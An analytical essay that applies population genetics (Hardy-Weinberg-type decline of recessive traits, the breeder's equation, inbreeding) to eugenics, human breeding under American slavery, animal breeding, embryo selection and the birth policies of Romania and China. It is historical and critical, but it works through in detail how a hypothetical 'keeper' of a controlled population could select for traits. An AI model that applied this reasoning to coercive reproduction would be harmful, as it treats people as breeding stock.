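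Galton wanted a larger number of outstanding people as well as a better average. Others thought a large population was dangerous. A comment published with Galton's 1905 paper defended parents who had small families against Theodore Roosevelt, who thought them disloyal to their race. It argued that a "swarming population" would do the race more harm, because people would have fewer opportunities and a harder struggle to survive. Laughlin wanted the federal government to judge immigrants mainly by their hereditary qualities, and in his comments on the subject he didn't consider how many people the country needed.

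Some eugenicists also cared little about keeping poor children alive and well. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who supported a socially responsible eugenics, complained in 1924 that many members of the Eugenics Education Society wanted lower taxes for parents like themselves but opposed measures to help poor children.

### Could barring births remove a trait?

Many eugenicists believed that feeblemindedness was *recessive*, meaning that a child has the condition only if both parents pass on the gene for it. A person with one copy is a healthy carrier. Let *q* be the frequency of the harmful version, as a share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people mate at random, a share *q*² of them have the condition and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. Now bar everyone with the condition from having children, and let everyone else have equally large families. Carriers are the only parents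 who can still pass the harmful version on, and half of their copies are harmful, so its frequency in the next generation is

*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Repeating the step gives *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, *q* is 1 in 100. After 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, *q* has fallen only to 1 in 200, and the condition still affects 1 person in 40,000. The decline is slow because 99 percent of the harmful copies are in carriers, who make up about one person in 50 and are not affected by the policy.

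Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist and committed eugenicist, first published a calculation of this kind for feeblemindedness in 1917, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. He started from an American estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded. He found that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations", or about 8,000 years (the formula gives 298 generations). Opponents of eugenics seized on the result, but Punnett suspected that the condition was not fully recessive, in which case it might be possible to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction as well.

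Restricting healthy carriers would have affected about a tenth of the population, on Punnett's own figures. Laughlin's model law already allowed for this, since it covered healthy people who would pass a harmful gene to half of their children. But Penrose (1946) thought that about two people in three probably carry at least one serious recessive defect, so such a rule could apply to most people.

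The statistician R. A. Fisher, another lifelong eugenicist, answered Punnett in 1924. He calculated that sterilizing everyone with the condition would cut its incidence by 17.4 percent in one generation and by more than 40 percent in three. The same formula gives these figures if the condition starts at 1 in 100, but the first generation's fall is only about 10 percent at 3 in 1,000 and 2 percent at 1 in 10,000. Fisher was asking how much a government could achieve soon, while the condition was still common, rather than how long it would take to get rid of it, as Punnett had.

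Fisher also disputed the assumption of random mating. He argued that feebleminded people drift into the lowest social class and marry within it. If carriers marry other carriers more often than they would by chance, more of the harmful copies are in people with the condition, and sterilizing those people removes more of the copies. He added that several genes were probably involved. Selection on traits that depend on many genes, such as height, follows a different rule, the breeder's equation, and can work much faster.

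The mathematics was sound, but Fisher took his evidence about marriage from Henry Goddard, an American psychologist whose research later scholars found full of confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication. Some eugenicists had distrusted American work on the subject well before Fisher used it. Prof Joe Cain's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarizes an attack in which the Galton Laboratory in London accused the Eugenics Record Office of biased data collection. The laboratory also criticized the office's advice that "weakness should marry strength". If the defect was recessive, such marriages would produce healthy-looking carriers and hide it for generations.

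### What the labels recorded

All of these calculations assume that the people who would be sterilized share a heritable condition. Galton had not established this even for civic worth. To show that civic worth followed a bell curve, he matched his classes to Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted people largely by how they earned a living and how much they earned. A workman with regular wages above 30 shillings a week counted as S, and someone with casual earnings as *t* or lower. Laughlin, who had epilepsy himself, included epileptics in his list of the "socially inadequate". He also included orphans, the homeless and paupers, whatever the cause of their condition.

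In *Paul Lombardo. Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, a review of Lombardo's later book on the Buck case, Burch (2009) notes that officials called a broad range of people "feebleminded". Willie Mallory described how they came to apply the word to her. In September 1916, while her husband George was away working at a sawmill, police arrested her at their home in Richmond on a charge of keeping a disorderly house, the usual term for a brothel. A doctor then asked her whether she could tell if bread had salt in it, and whether a picture on the wall showed a dog or a lady. She remembered him saying that he could not "get that woman in", and a probation officer telling him to write that she was "unable to control her nerves". He did, and Priddy sterilized her and her daughter Jessie at the Colony.

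George Mallory wrote to Priddy to demand the return of another daughter, Nannie, who was still there. "I am a humanbeen as well as you are," Mallory told him. Priddy threatened to have him arrested. A court freed Nannie, but a jury accepted Priddy's claim that he had operated on her mother for medical reasons. According to later accounts, the judge warned Priddy to stop such operations until the law changed, and this was one reason Priddy wanted the act of 1924.

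Priddy wrote a lot about heredity, but most of his complaints were about conduct, such as prostitution, drunkenness and living on charity. The case against Carrie Buck rested largely on her having a child and no husband. Sterilizing women for such reasons prevents births among poor women whom officials disapprove of, but it cannot remove a gene for feeblemindedness if the women don't carry one.

Lionel Penrose tested the hereditary theory on patients at an institution in Colchester, England, and reported in 1938 that mental deficiency had many different causes, some genetic and some environmental. He later used Fisher's statistical methods to show that relatives resembled one another less than a simple genetic account predicted, and that part of the resemblance came from growing up in the same home. He concluded that a slight improvement in people's surroundings within one generation could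 easily outweigh any genetic effect of some people having more children than others.

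## Why more births and stricter selection compete

Punnett's figure of 8,000 years applied only to a rare recessive condition. For traits that depend on many genes, animal breeders use a short equation to predict the pace of change. The equation also helps show when a keeper has to give up births to change a trait.

### The breeder's equation

The equation is

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents stand above the average of their own generation, and *R* is how far their children's generation stands above that same average. *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from additive genetic differences, where each gene copy adds or subtracts about the same amount whatever else the child inherits. If the chosen parents are on average 10 cm taller than their generation's average and the heritability is 0.8, their children will on average be 8 cm taller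 than that generation's average.

*Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) credits the equation to the animal breeder Jay Lush and derives it from the resemblance between parents and children. On average, children's heights are *h*² times as far from the population mean as the midpoint between their parents' heights. Averaging over all the chosen couples gives the equation. Galton's figure of two-thirds for height was an estimate of *h*².

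If a trait's heritability is low, even very strict selection changes it little. When Virginia sterilized women for being poor or unmarried mothers, the selection differential *S* may have been large and the response *R* close to zero.

To compare selection on different traits, breeders divide *S* by the standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely a trait varies. The result is the *selection intensity*, *i*, and the equation becomes *R* = *ih*²*σ*. For a trait that follows a bell curve, *i* depends only on the share of the population that breeds. It is about 0.80 if the top half breed, 1.40 for the top 20 percent, 1.76 for the top 10 percent and 2.67 for the top 1 percent. Going from the top 20 percent to the top 1 percent cuts the number of parents by 95 percent but does not quite double the intensity.

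A keeper can also select more strictly in one sex than in the other, and the overall intensity is then the average of the two. Walsh gives the example of a plant breeder who picks the plants with the most seed after pollen from the whole field has fertilized them. Because the breeder has selected the mothers but not the fathers, the response is half what it would be if both were selected equally strictly.

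### An example with height

Suppose a keeper controls 1,000 women and 1,000 men and wants the next generation to be taller but no smaller in number. Height has a heritability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 7 cm within each sex. The tallest 20 percent of each sex average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so if only they have children, the next generation will be 1.40 × 0.8 × 7, or 7.8 cm, taller on average. But to keep the population at 2,000, the 200 women selected must raise an average of ten children each to adulthood.

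Now suppose that every woman has children but only the tallest 1 percent of men father them. The selection intensity is 2.67 for men and zero for women, for an average of 1.33, and the gain is 7.5 cm. Each woman raises two children, and each of the ten men fathers 200. This is close to Jefferson's imagined harem, except that he wanted to choose the women too.

The table compares these schemes with three others. The last column shows how fast the population becomes inbred.

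| Who has children | Gain in height | Children per mother | Rise in inbreeding per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest half of each sex | 4.5 cm | 4 | 0.05% |
| Tallest 20% of each sex | 7.8 cm | 10 | 0.13% |
| All women, tallest 10% of men | 4.9 cm | 2 | 0.14% |
| All women, tallest 1% of men | 7.5 cm | 2 | 1.3% |
| Tallest 1% of each sex | 14.9 cm | 200 | 2.5% |

More births and stricter selection compete mainly when a keeper selects among women. Pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, so each woman the keeper excludes leaves more births for the others to make up. Excluding men doesn't reduce births until very few men are left, because one man can father children with many women. For the same reason, an owner who hired out an enslaved man to father children lost no births among the women he himself enslaved.

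A keeper who also wants the population to grow has even less room to choose. If a mother can raise at most *m* children to adulthood, and the next generation is to be *g* times as large, then at least a fraction 2*g*/*m* of the women must have children. If *m* is four, a keeper who holds the population steady can exclude half of the women, which adds 2.2 cm to the children's height, but a keeper who doubles the population every generation cannot exclude any.

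The enslaved population of the United States grew about 1.8-fold every 25 years between 1810 and 1860. At that rate, and with four surviving children per mother, 91 percent of women would have needed to have children. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a conversion table for animal breeders, gives a rule for calculating selection intensity when more than half of a population breeds. By that rule, excluding the shortest 9 percent of women would have added only half a centimeter to the next generation's average height. A slaveholder who wanted this much growth therefore had little to gain from selecting which women had children.

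Selection also becomes less effective after the first generation. The chosen parents are more alike than the population they came from, so their children vary less and the keeper has less to choose from. Walsh gives a formula for this loss, named after the geneticist Michael Bulmer. If the parents are the tallest 20 percent of each sex, the second generation's gain by this formula is 6.2 cm instead of 7.8 cm. With all women and the tallest 1 percent of men, the second gain is 6.6 cm, because the mothers are as varied as before. Both schemes add about 14 cm over two generations, but the one that includes all women does so without reducing births.

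### The price of using few fathers

With only ten fathers in each generation, nearly everyone soon becomes related. A child's *inbreeding* is the chance that the two copies of a gene it inherits both descend from one copy in a shared ancestor. This chance rises faster in small populations, and a population with few fathers behaves like a small one. With *M* fathers and *F* mothers, its effective size is

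4*MF* / (*M* + *F*)

Ten fathers and 1,000 mothers give an effective population of about 40, although 1,010 people have children. Inbreeding rises each generation by one divided by twice the effective population, which here is about 1.3 percent. After five generations the average child would be as inbred as the child of first cousins, and after ten or eleven as inbred as the child of half-siblings. The real figures would probably be somewhat worse, because height runs in families and the tallest men of later generations would often be half-brothers.

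Inbreeding makes recessive conditions more common. Let *q* again be the frequency of the harmful version of a gene and let *f* be the average inbreeding. The share of people with the condition is, on average, *q*² + *fq*(1 − *q*). Five generations of the ten-father scheme would raise the frequency of a condition from 1 in 10,000 people under random mating to about 7 in 10,000. Every other rare recessive condition in the population would tend to become more common too, and Penrose estimated that most people carry a gene for at least one.

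A keeper can avoid most of the inbreeding by using more fathers. If the tallest 10 percent of men have children, inbreeding rises only about a ninth as fast, but the gain in height falls from 7.5 to 4.9 cm.

### Foxes and chickens

How much a keeper has to give up also depends on the species. If each female can have many offspring, a breeder can exclude most females and still fill the next generation. If the species matures quickly, the breeder can also complete more rounds of selection in the same time. Walsh calculates the yearly response to selection by dividing the response per generation by the parents' average age when their offspring are born. If that age is 25, a gain of 7.8 cm per generation is about 3 mm a year.

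Earlier childbearing serves both aims because it leaves time for more children and shortens each generation, which speeds up selection. The early marriages Galton wanted for his diploma holders would have had both effects. But a breeder who waits can judge candidates better, from their adult traits and perhaps their offspring.

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, and about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females bred in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. If tameness follows a bell curve, the selection intensity averaged across the sexes was about 1.73. *Human Social Evolution* gives a figure of about 10 percent for both sexes together, which implies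 nearly the same intensity.

With a fifth of the females breeding, each mother had to leave ten surviving cubs to keep numbers steady, the same number as the women in the height example. But a vixen bears several cubs in a litter and can mate before she is a year old. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported that 18 percent of cubs were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35 percent by the twentieth. After about forty years of breeding, less than two human generations, the share was 70 to 80 percent.

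The breeders also tried to limit inbreeding. *Geometric morphometric investigation* describes occasional matings with foxes from other farms, while *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the tame foxes as a closed line, now with about 300 breeding animals. Bringing in outside animals effectively reduces inbreeding, but a keeper can do this only while an unrelated population is available.

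Later researchers have criticized how people interpret the experiment, because the foxes were not wild when it began. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had kept foxes with fine fur that would breed in captivity. *Being a Dog* describes this Canadian stock as already selected for docility over more than 50 generations. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how long it takes to tame a wild animal. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* concludes from the fast early response that the founders already carried the genetic variation that selection acted on.

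The other dispute is about the side effects of selection. Belyaev's followers thought that selecting for tameness also produced the floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts the tame foxes are known for. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for this "domestication syndrome" problematic, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared traits of domesticated animals to changes in how they reproduce. These criticisms don't undermine the main result, that strict selection made foxes from the same stock much friendlier, but they make it harder to say what else a keeper would change by selecting for one trait.

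Producers of broiler chickens, the kind raised for meat, want as many birds as they can sell and want each bird to grow fast on little feed. They can have both because different birds do the breeding. Breeding companies select a small number of parents, while the broilers go to slaughter at five or six weeks, months before they could reproduce.

A hen can produce well over a hundred chicks in a laying season. If 100 survive and half are female, a breeder needs only one daughter in 50 to replace the mothers, which allows a selection intensity of 2.42 among females without shrinking the flock. In a human population whose mothers raise four children each, replacing the mothers would take one daughter in two, so the selection intensity among females could reach only 0.80.

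Researchers have kept some chicken lines unselected since the 1950s and can raise them alongside modern birds. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, birds of the 1957 type weighed 0.90 kg at 56 days, and birds of the 2005 type weighed 4.20 kg. The modern type also needed about a third less feed per gram gained. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cites the 2014 work of Martin Zuidhof and colleagues, who found that growth rates had risen by more than 400 percent. It also cites an earlier comparison in which a 2001 broiler reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while the 1957 line took more than 100 days.

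Selecting poultry for faster growth has also increased their numbers. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that the time to market weight has fallen from 10 to 12 weeks in the 1950s to 5 to 6 weeks now, so a farmer can raise roughly twice as many birds a year in the same shed. In slaveholders' terms, faster growth lowers the cost of upkeep and shortens the wait for a return.

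The muscles of chickens bred for rapid growth have outgrown their hearts and lungs. This can leave the birds short of oxygen and prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that kills many birds at high altitude. Rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health*. Breeders also have to ration the parent birds' feed, because their appetites would otherwise make them too fat to reproduce well. In this respect, rapid growth still competes with the number of offspring.

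Selection for faster growth in broiler chickens may be nearing its limit. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that broilers growing at their apparent biological limit would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than the fast-growing birds of the 2010s.

### Choosing embryos instead of parents

The schemes above change a trait by deciding who may become a parent. With in vitro fertilization (IVF), someone can instead choose among several embryos from the same couple, so selection no longer has to exclude anyone from parenthood or reduce the number of births.

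Several American companies now sell this kind of selection. They add up the small effects of many DNA variants to give each embryo a score for a trait or disease. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported that by December 2026 one of them, Nucleus Genomics, was offering predictions of height, body mass index and intelligence.

The possible gain follows from the same reasoning as the breeder's equation. Embryos from one couple differ by about half as much genetic variance as the whole population. On average, the best of ten stands 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. If a score accounts for a share *v* of the variation in a trait, choosing the top embryo of ten gains

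1.54 × *σ* × √(*v*/2)

Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts *v* at about 10 percent for the average trait. At that accuracy, the gain in height would be 2.4 cm. A perfect score, with *v* equal to height's heritability of 0.8, would give 6.8 cm, nearly as much as barring 80 percent of people from having children.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points, assuming that a score could explain a third of the variation in intelligence. Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the top embryo instead of a random one would add only about half as much.

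Even these figures may be too high for many couples. Companies base their scores mostly on studies of people of European ancestry, and Porneso says the scores predict less well for others and can change with the environment. He adds that the method works best for people who can produce ten or more viable embryos, which many of the infertile couples who use IVF cannot do. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that current evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of this screening.

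### Eggs and sperm from other cells

The supply of eggs would no longer be a limit if laboratories could make eggs from blood or skin cells. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi did this in mice, turning skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs that produced healthy pups.

Human cells have proved harder. Conception's company report *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (June 2026) describes early egg cells that began as blood cells and developed inside miniature ovaries, but the company has not yet grown them to maturity. Work on sperm is at a similar stage. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (August 2026) reports that a University of Pennsylvania team turned ordinary body cells into early-stage human sperm cells. The team grew them in tissue transplanted into mice, and some began the cell division that produces sperm, but none matured fully, according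 to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*.

Vazquez (2026), in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*, describes a different route. In preliminary work, researchers used the technique that produced Dolly the sheep to make human eggs that could be fertilized. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor's egg, so each attempt still uses up a woman's egg.

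An unlimited supply of eggs would bring diminishing returns in embryo selection, since the best of 1,000 embryos is only about twice as far above the mean as the best of ten. The greater benefit to a keeper would be that one woman could become the genetic mother of hundreds of children while other women carried the pregnancies. The tallest 1 percent of each sex could then supply the genes for the whole next generation, raising average height by 14.9 cm. Every woman could still give birth to two children, but most would have no genetic children. Inbreeding would rise by 2.5 percent a generation because there would still be very few genetic parents.

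Laboratory eggs and sperm would also allow repeated selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, make eggs and sperm from their cells, combine these into new embryos and choose again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, first described this process, called *iterated embryo selection*, in 2009.

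Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the effects of embryo selection on intelligence in 2014. They assumed that a score could identify all the additive genetic differences and that these accounted for half of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then raise IQ by about 11.5 points. They estimated a total gain of less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten, with diminishing returns. In their abstract, which MIRI's *New Paper* reproduces, they expect ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and very large effects only if it is combined with eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

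Twelve years later, nobody has completed even one round in humans. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that the main obstacle is giving a cell the right *epigenetic* state, rather than the scores or making a cell with the desired genes. The epigenetic state is the set of chemical marks that control which genes are active, and it must be right for the cell to develop into a healthy baby.

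### Gene editing and artificial wombs

Editing an embryo's DNA would remove the need for selection, since any couple's child could receive the variants a keeper wanted. In June 2026 a Columbia University team reported on *base editing*, which alters a single letter of DNA, in two-cell human embryos. According to *Gene Editing in Human Embryos Advances With Base Editing Techniques*, the team made one intended change in about three-quarters of the embryos' cells without unwanted mutations. The remaining cells lacked the change, so a child from such an embryo would have both edited and unedited cells.

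Editing is better suited to diseases with a single genetic cause than to traits like height. A variant that increases height adds 0.1 to 1 mm per copy, by Porneso's figures. Matching the 7.8 cm gain from one generation of strict selection would therefore take 39 to 390 variants, each edited in both copies. This calculation holds only if the variants themselves cause the extra height, but most of them lie in DNA with no known function.

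Manhattan Genomics was the first company to announce plans to edit embryos that could become babies, although American regulations prohibited this at the time (Michigan Public, 2025). It closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, but one of them, Cathy Tie, has started another company with similar aims (Undark, 2026).

Artificial wombs would address the limit on births. Current research aims to help babies born extremely early by letting them continue developing in fluid while a device supplies oxygen through the umbilical cord. A Barcelona project has kept animal fetuses alive this way for 21 days, and Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026) reports survival to 13 months after birth with good brain development. By November the team was preparing a first human trial for babies born at 22 to 26 weeks of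 pregnancy, according to El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno* (2026).

Matt Kemp, who leads an Australian group, is less optimistic about the timing. He told reporters that clinical use was at least 10 to 15 years away, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026). He hopes to give babies another three or four weeks of development. Both devices take over only after about five months of pregnancy, so neither would let a keeper produce more children than women can carry.

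A device that could gestate a child from conception to birth would remove that limit. A keeper could then choose very few genetic parents and still have any number of births. Each child would still need food and years of care, so the cost of upkeep in the slaveholder's inequality would remain.

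## Keepers who pursued both aims at once

Without laboratory methods, slaveholders faced a trade-off between more births and stricter selection, but some of the people they enslaved remembered them trying for both. Those memories are the best reason to doubt that breeding for numbers and breeding for traits are separate. Laws in twentieth-century Romania and China are another reason, because both governments included heredity in their laws on births.

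### Owners who chose the parents

In October 1936, Pearl Randolph interviewed Louisa Everett, who was about 90, and her husband Sam in Mulberry, Florida, for the Federal Writers' Project, which was collecting the memories of formerly enslaved people. The Everetts had met as children on a plantation near Norfolk, Virginia, where Jim McClain held more than a hundred people. If McClain thought a man and a woman would have strong, healthy children, he forced them together, even if they had other spouses. He also forced couples together if they were not having children fast enough. He ordered Louisa and Sam to have sex in front of him while he carried a bullwhip over his shoulder. Louisa said that because they were healthy and had "fine, big babies", he never forced another man on her.

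McClain thus used one method for both aims, but some of what he did served neither. He invited friends to watch, and they raped women of their choosing. He also kept pregnant women in the fields until labor began, and some gave birth there, which put their children's health at risk.

Charlotte Martin, who was 82, told an interviewer that her owner in Florida, Judge Wilkerson, had kept the strongest men and women for breeding. He gave the huskiest babies the best care because sturdy youths sold for the highest prices. John Henry Kemp's owner in Mississippi let people mate only at his command. According to the summary by Kemp's interviewer, the owner wanted "more and stronger slaves" to sell.

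Maggie Stenhouse, in Arkansas, described "stockmen", whom owners weighed, tested, fed well and kept out of the fields. A slaveholder would rent one and shut him in a room overnight with several young women. Stenhouse said the women nearly killed him. If the man said the next morning that he had done nothing, the slaveholder owed no fee.

A few people remembered owners barring someone from having children or from marrying. An unnamed person in Kentucky said that owners allowed only strong, healthy women to have children, often with men other than their husbands. In Alabama, Sarah Porter's owner would not let her marry Andy White because the owner thought light-skinned men were weaker. The couple ran away, married and had eleven children.

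### Were slaveholders early eugenicists?

*The master whished to reproduce* (Djelid, 2024) argues from such testimony that slaveholders cared about both the "quality" and the quantity of the people they owned. Slaveholders encouraged couples of similar size and value and discouraged others, which Djelid calls "proto-eugenic" because it came before Galton named eugenics. She acknowledges that eugenicists tried to stop people they considered inferior from having children, while slaveholders considered everyone they enslaved inferior and wanted them to have more. Her comparison therefore depends on how owners chose among enslaved people.

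Some witnesses were closer to the events than others. Louisa Everett was about 19 at emancipation and described what an owner had done to her. Martin was about 11 and Kemp about 8. Stenhouse was probably born around the end of the war, so she was repeating what others had told her. The interviewers also paraphrased much of what they heard, so Martin's "strongest and best" may not be her own words. Still, it is hard to believe that all of them were wrong, because they had lived in different states and described similar practices, and the Everetts told their story only after some persuasion.

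Owners' papers add little evidence. Djelid found one damaged letter, written in Kentucky in 1817, whose writer wanted a man named Charles and a woman the writer owned "brought together" and mentioned an offer of 750 dollars. She reads it as a plan to produce children. But the quoted lines don't mention children or strength, and the writer may only have wanted to unite a couple by buying one of them. Owners may have written so little about the practice because they were ashamed of it or because it was rare. Djelid adds that they may have thought forced matings too ordinary to mention, or that their papers may not have survived. She writes in her thesis that the pandemic kept her mostly to digital archives until the final months of her research, so there may be more to find.

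Djelid finds little evidence that owners ran breeding farms and thinks they matched people mostly unsystematically. There is even less evidence that they barred the weak from having children. At one point Djelid attributes the Kentucky passage to Stenhouse, but Stenhouse's interview does not contain it, so there is only one witness, not two. The very high birth rates in the census also make it unlikely that owners kept many women from having children.

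An owner could not raise the average just by pairing the strong with the strong. He also had to leave some people out or get more children from the people he preferred. Suppose one man and one woman are each 10 cm taller than the average for their sex, another man and woman are each 10 cm shorter, and height has a heritability of 0.8. If the tall pair have children together, those children will average 8 cm above the mean, and the short pair's children will average 8 cm below it. If each tall person has children with a short one, both couples' children will average the mean height. Provided the couples have equally large families, the overall average is the same in both cases. An owner who paired the strong with the strong would likewise get some more valuable children and some less valuable ones.

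Slaveholders who used stockmen pursued both aims by selecting which men fathered children, since excluding some men did not reduce the number of births. Luke Blackshear, whose owner in Alabama called him the "Giant Breeder", fathered 56 children, according to his grandchild Ida Blackshear Hutchinson. J. W. Whitefield's father told him that slaveholders in North Carolina reserved healthy, robust boys for breeding and did not bother about puny ones.

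Mollie Williams's account of her parents, Martin and Marylin, shows how a slaveholder might weigh the two aims. A slaveholder named George had moved from Virginia to Mississippi with too little money to buy many people. On his uncle's advice, he went to an auction to find a couple who could have children. He bought Martin and also wanted Marylin, who was "big an' strengthy", but could not afford both. His uncle, John Davenport, bought her and lent her to him. They agreed that Davenport would own her first child, George the second, and so on. They chose a strong mother but divided the children by birth order, without regard to quality, so each man must have expected almost any child to be worth having.

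### Darwin and the Prussian grenadiers

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), denied that anyone had bred people as farmers breed animals. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder deliberately chooses the parents, from unconscious selection, in which an owner keeps the most useful animals and so changes the breed without meaning to. He wrote that no people had been "so completely subjugated by other men" that their masters had unconsciously selected them for usefulness, and that no one had deliberately matched particular men and women except in "the well-known case of the Prussian grenadiers".

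Darwin's claim about matching is false if even one of the accounts from the American South is true, and Everett's is hard to dismiss. Martin's memory that the huskiest babies got the best care also fits what Darwin meant by unconscious selection. Darwin could have read about forced matching before he wrote, because Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, described a case in his 1845 autobiography. A farmer named Edward Covey bought a woman named Caroline as a "breeder", hired a man from another owner and locked the two in together every night until she became pregnant with twins. Covey was poor, could afford only one person and wanted more. He paired them to get any children at all, so deliberate matching is not always a sign of breeding for traits.

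Darwin also made a larger point, that humans are not a domesticated breed, and the testimony does little to undermine it. Suppose that one owner in twenty let only the tallest tenth of men father children. By the breeder's equation, the next generation on those plantations would average 4.9 cm taller, but the whole enslaved population would gain only a quarter of a centimeter. About two generations passed between the import ban of 1808 and the Civil War, so the total gain would have been about half a centimeter, which changes in diet could easily have hidden. Slaveholders may well have selected who had children, but on too small a scale to change the population noticeably.

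Darwin's exception, the Prussian grenadiers, is less certain than he made it sound. Frederick William I, who ruled Prussia from 1713 to 1740, certainly collected tall soldiers. His agents paid large sums for some across Europe and kidnapped others, and the usual minimum height for his Potsdam regiment was about 188 cm. But the evidence that he made these men marry tall women is mostly anecdotal. Darwin gave no measurements or records, writing only that "it is asserted" that many tall men grew up in the villages where the grenadiers lived with their tall wives.

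Even if the villages did produce tall men, this would not show that the king had arranged the marriages. Suppose the grenadiers stood 20 cm above the average man of their time. If they married women of average height, each couple would average 10 cm above the mean for their sex, and their children would average 8 cm above it. If the wives were 10 cm taller than average, the children would average 12 cm above the mean. The villagers would have noticed tall children in either case. The king's successor broke up most of the regiment in 1740, so a breeding scheme would have had little more than one generation to work.

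Frederick William chose his guards for their height, but he also wanted more subjects of any height. In 1732 he invited Protestants whom the Archbishop of Salzburg had expelled, and well over 10,000 of them settled in East Prussia, where plague had emptied many farms.

### Romania after Decree 770

Romania's Communist government could expect to tax, employ and conscript the children born there, though it could not sell them or borrow against them. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led the party since 1965, wanted a much larger population. Abortion was then legal and the country's main method of birth control. Romanian women had about 1.1 million abortions in 1965, or four for every live birth.

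Romania's Decree 770, issued on October 1, 1966, banned most abortions. It made exceptions for women over 45, women who already had four children, victims of rape or incest, and women whose lives were in danger. A companion decree set prison terms for illegal abortions. The government also made contraceptives very hard to get and taxed childless people over 25 more heavily, whether or not they were married.

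Births rose from 273,678 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, and the average number of children per woman rose from about 1.9 to 3.7. But births soon fell again as women found illegal ways to end pregnancies. By 1983 the birth rate had returned to its 1966 level, and the government responded with stricter enforcement, including gynecological examinations at workplaces.

Many women died as a result. In 1965 there were about 86 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. By 1989 there were about 170, the highest rate in Europe. With about 370,000 births that year, about 630 women died, nearly nine in ten of them after abortions. The government that overthrew Ceaușescu legalized abortion in December 1989, and the death rate fell by half within a year. Abortions killed roughly 10,000 women while the decree was in force.

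Romania's policy aimed at numbers, and it harmed children. Unlike Jefferson, who counted children *raised*, Romanian officials had targets for births. Infant mortality rose from about 47 per 1,000 births in 1967 to almost 60 in 1968. By the end of the 1980s perhaps 100,000 children were living in institutions, many because their parents could not support them. Officials classed some disabled children as "irrecoverable" and sent them to homes where many died of cold, hunger and neglect.

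Decree 770 contained a eugenic clause. It allowed an abortion if either parent had a serious hereditary disease, or if the woman had a severe physical or mental disability. The government accepted the loss of these births while it punished women for preventing others. But the clause only permitted abortion, and a couple with a hereditary disease could still have as many children as they liked. Like the owners who favored husky babies, Romanian officials cared which children they got, but they gave up very few births to satisfy that preference.

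### Quantity and quality in China

In an open letter of September 1980, China's Communist Party asked its members to have only one child per couple to keep the population below the government's ceiling of 1.2 billion in 2000. The 1982 constitution made family planning a duty of both husband and wife. Article 2 of the Population and Family Planning Law, passed in 2001, called for both controlling the size of the population and raising its "quality".

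The Chinese word for this quality, *suzhi*, covers education and conduct as well as health. Officials argued that parents and the state could spend more on each child if fewer were born. A government that raises *suzhi* through better schools and food is not breeding for traits, because the policy doesn't depend on who the parents are.

Other laws did select parents. In 1988 Gansu province banned people with severe intellectual disabilities from having children and required their sterilization before marriage. Officials soon reported more than 5,000 operations. The national Maternal and Infant Health Care Law of 1994, which officials had first presented as a eugenics law, required medical examinations before marriage. Under Article 10, when doctors found a serious genetic disease that they thought made someone unfit to have children, the couple could marry only if they agreed to long-term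 contraception or sterilization. The government made the examinations voluntary in 2003, and few couples had them after that.

The ceiling affected far more people. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilized about 20 million people, several thousand times the number in Gansu, mostly because they already had two or more children and not because of their traits. The ceiling also worked against the kind of selection Galton wanted. City couples, who had more schooling on average, could usually have only one child, while many provinces allowed rural couples a second if the first was a girl.

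One common exemption combined both aims. Provincial rules often allowed a second child if the first had a non-hereditary disability that would prevent them from working normally. Officials would let parents exceed the birth limit to replace a future worker, unless they expected the next child to inherit the condition.

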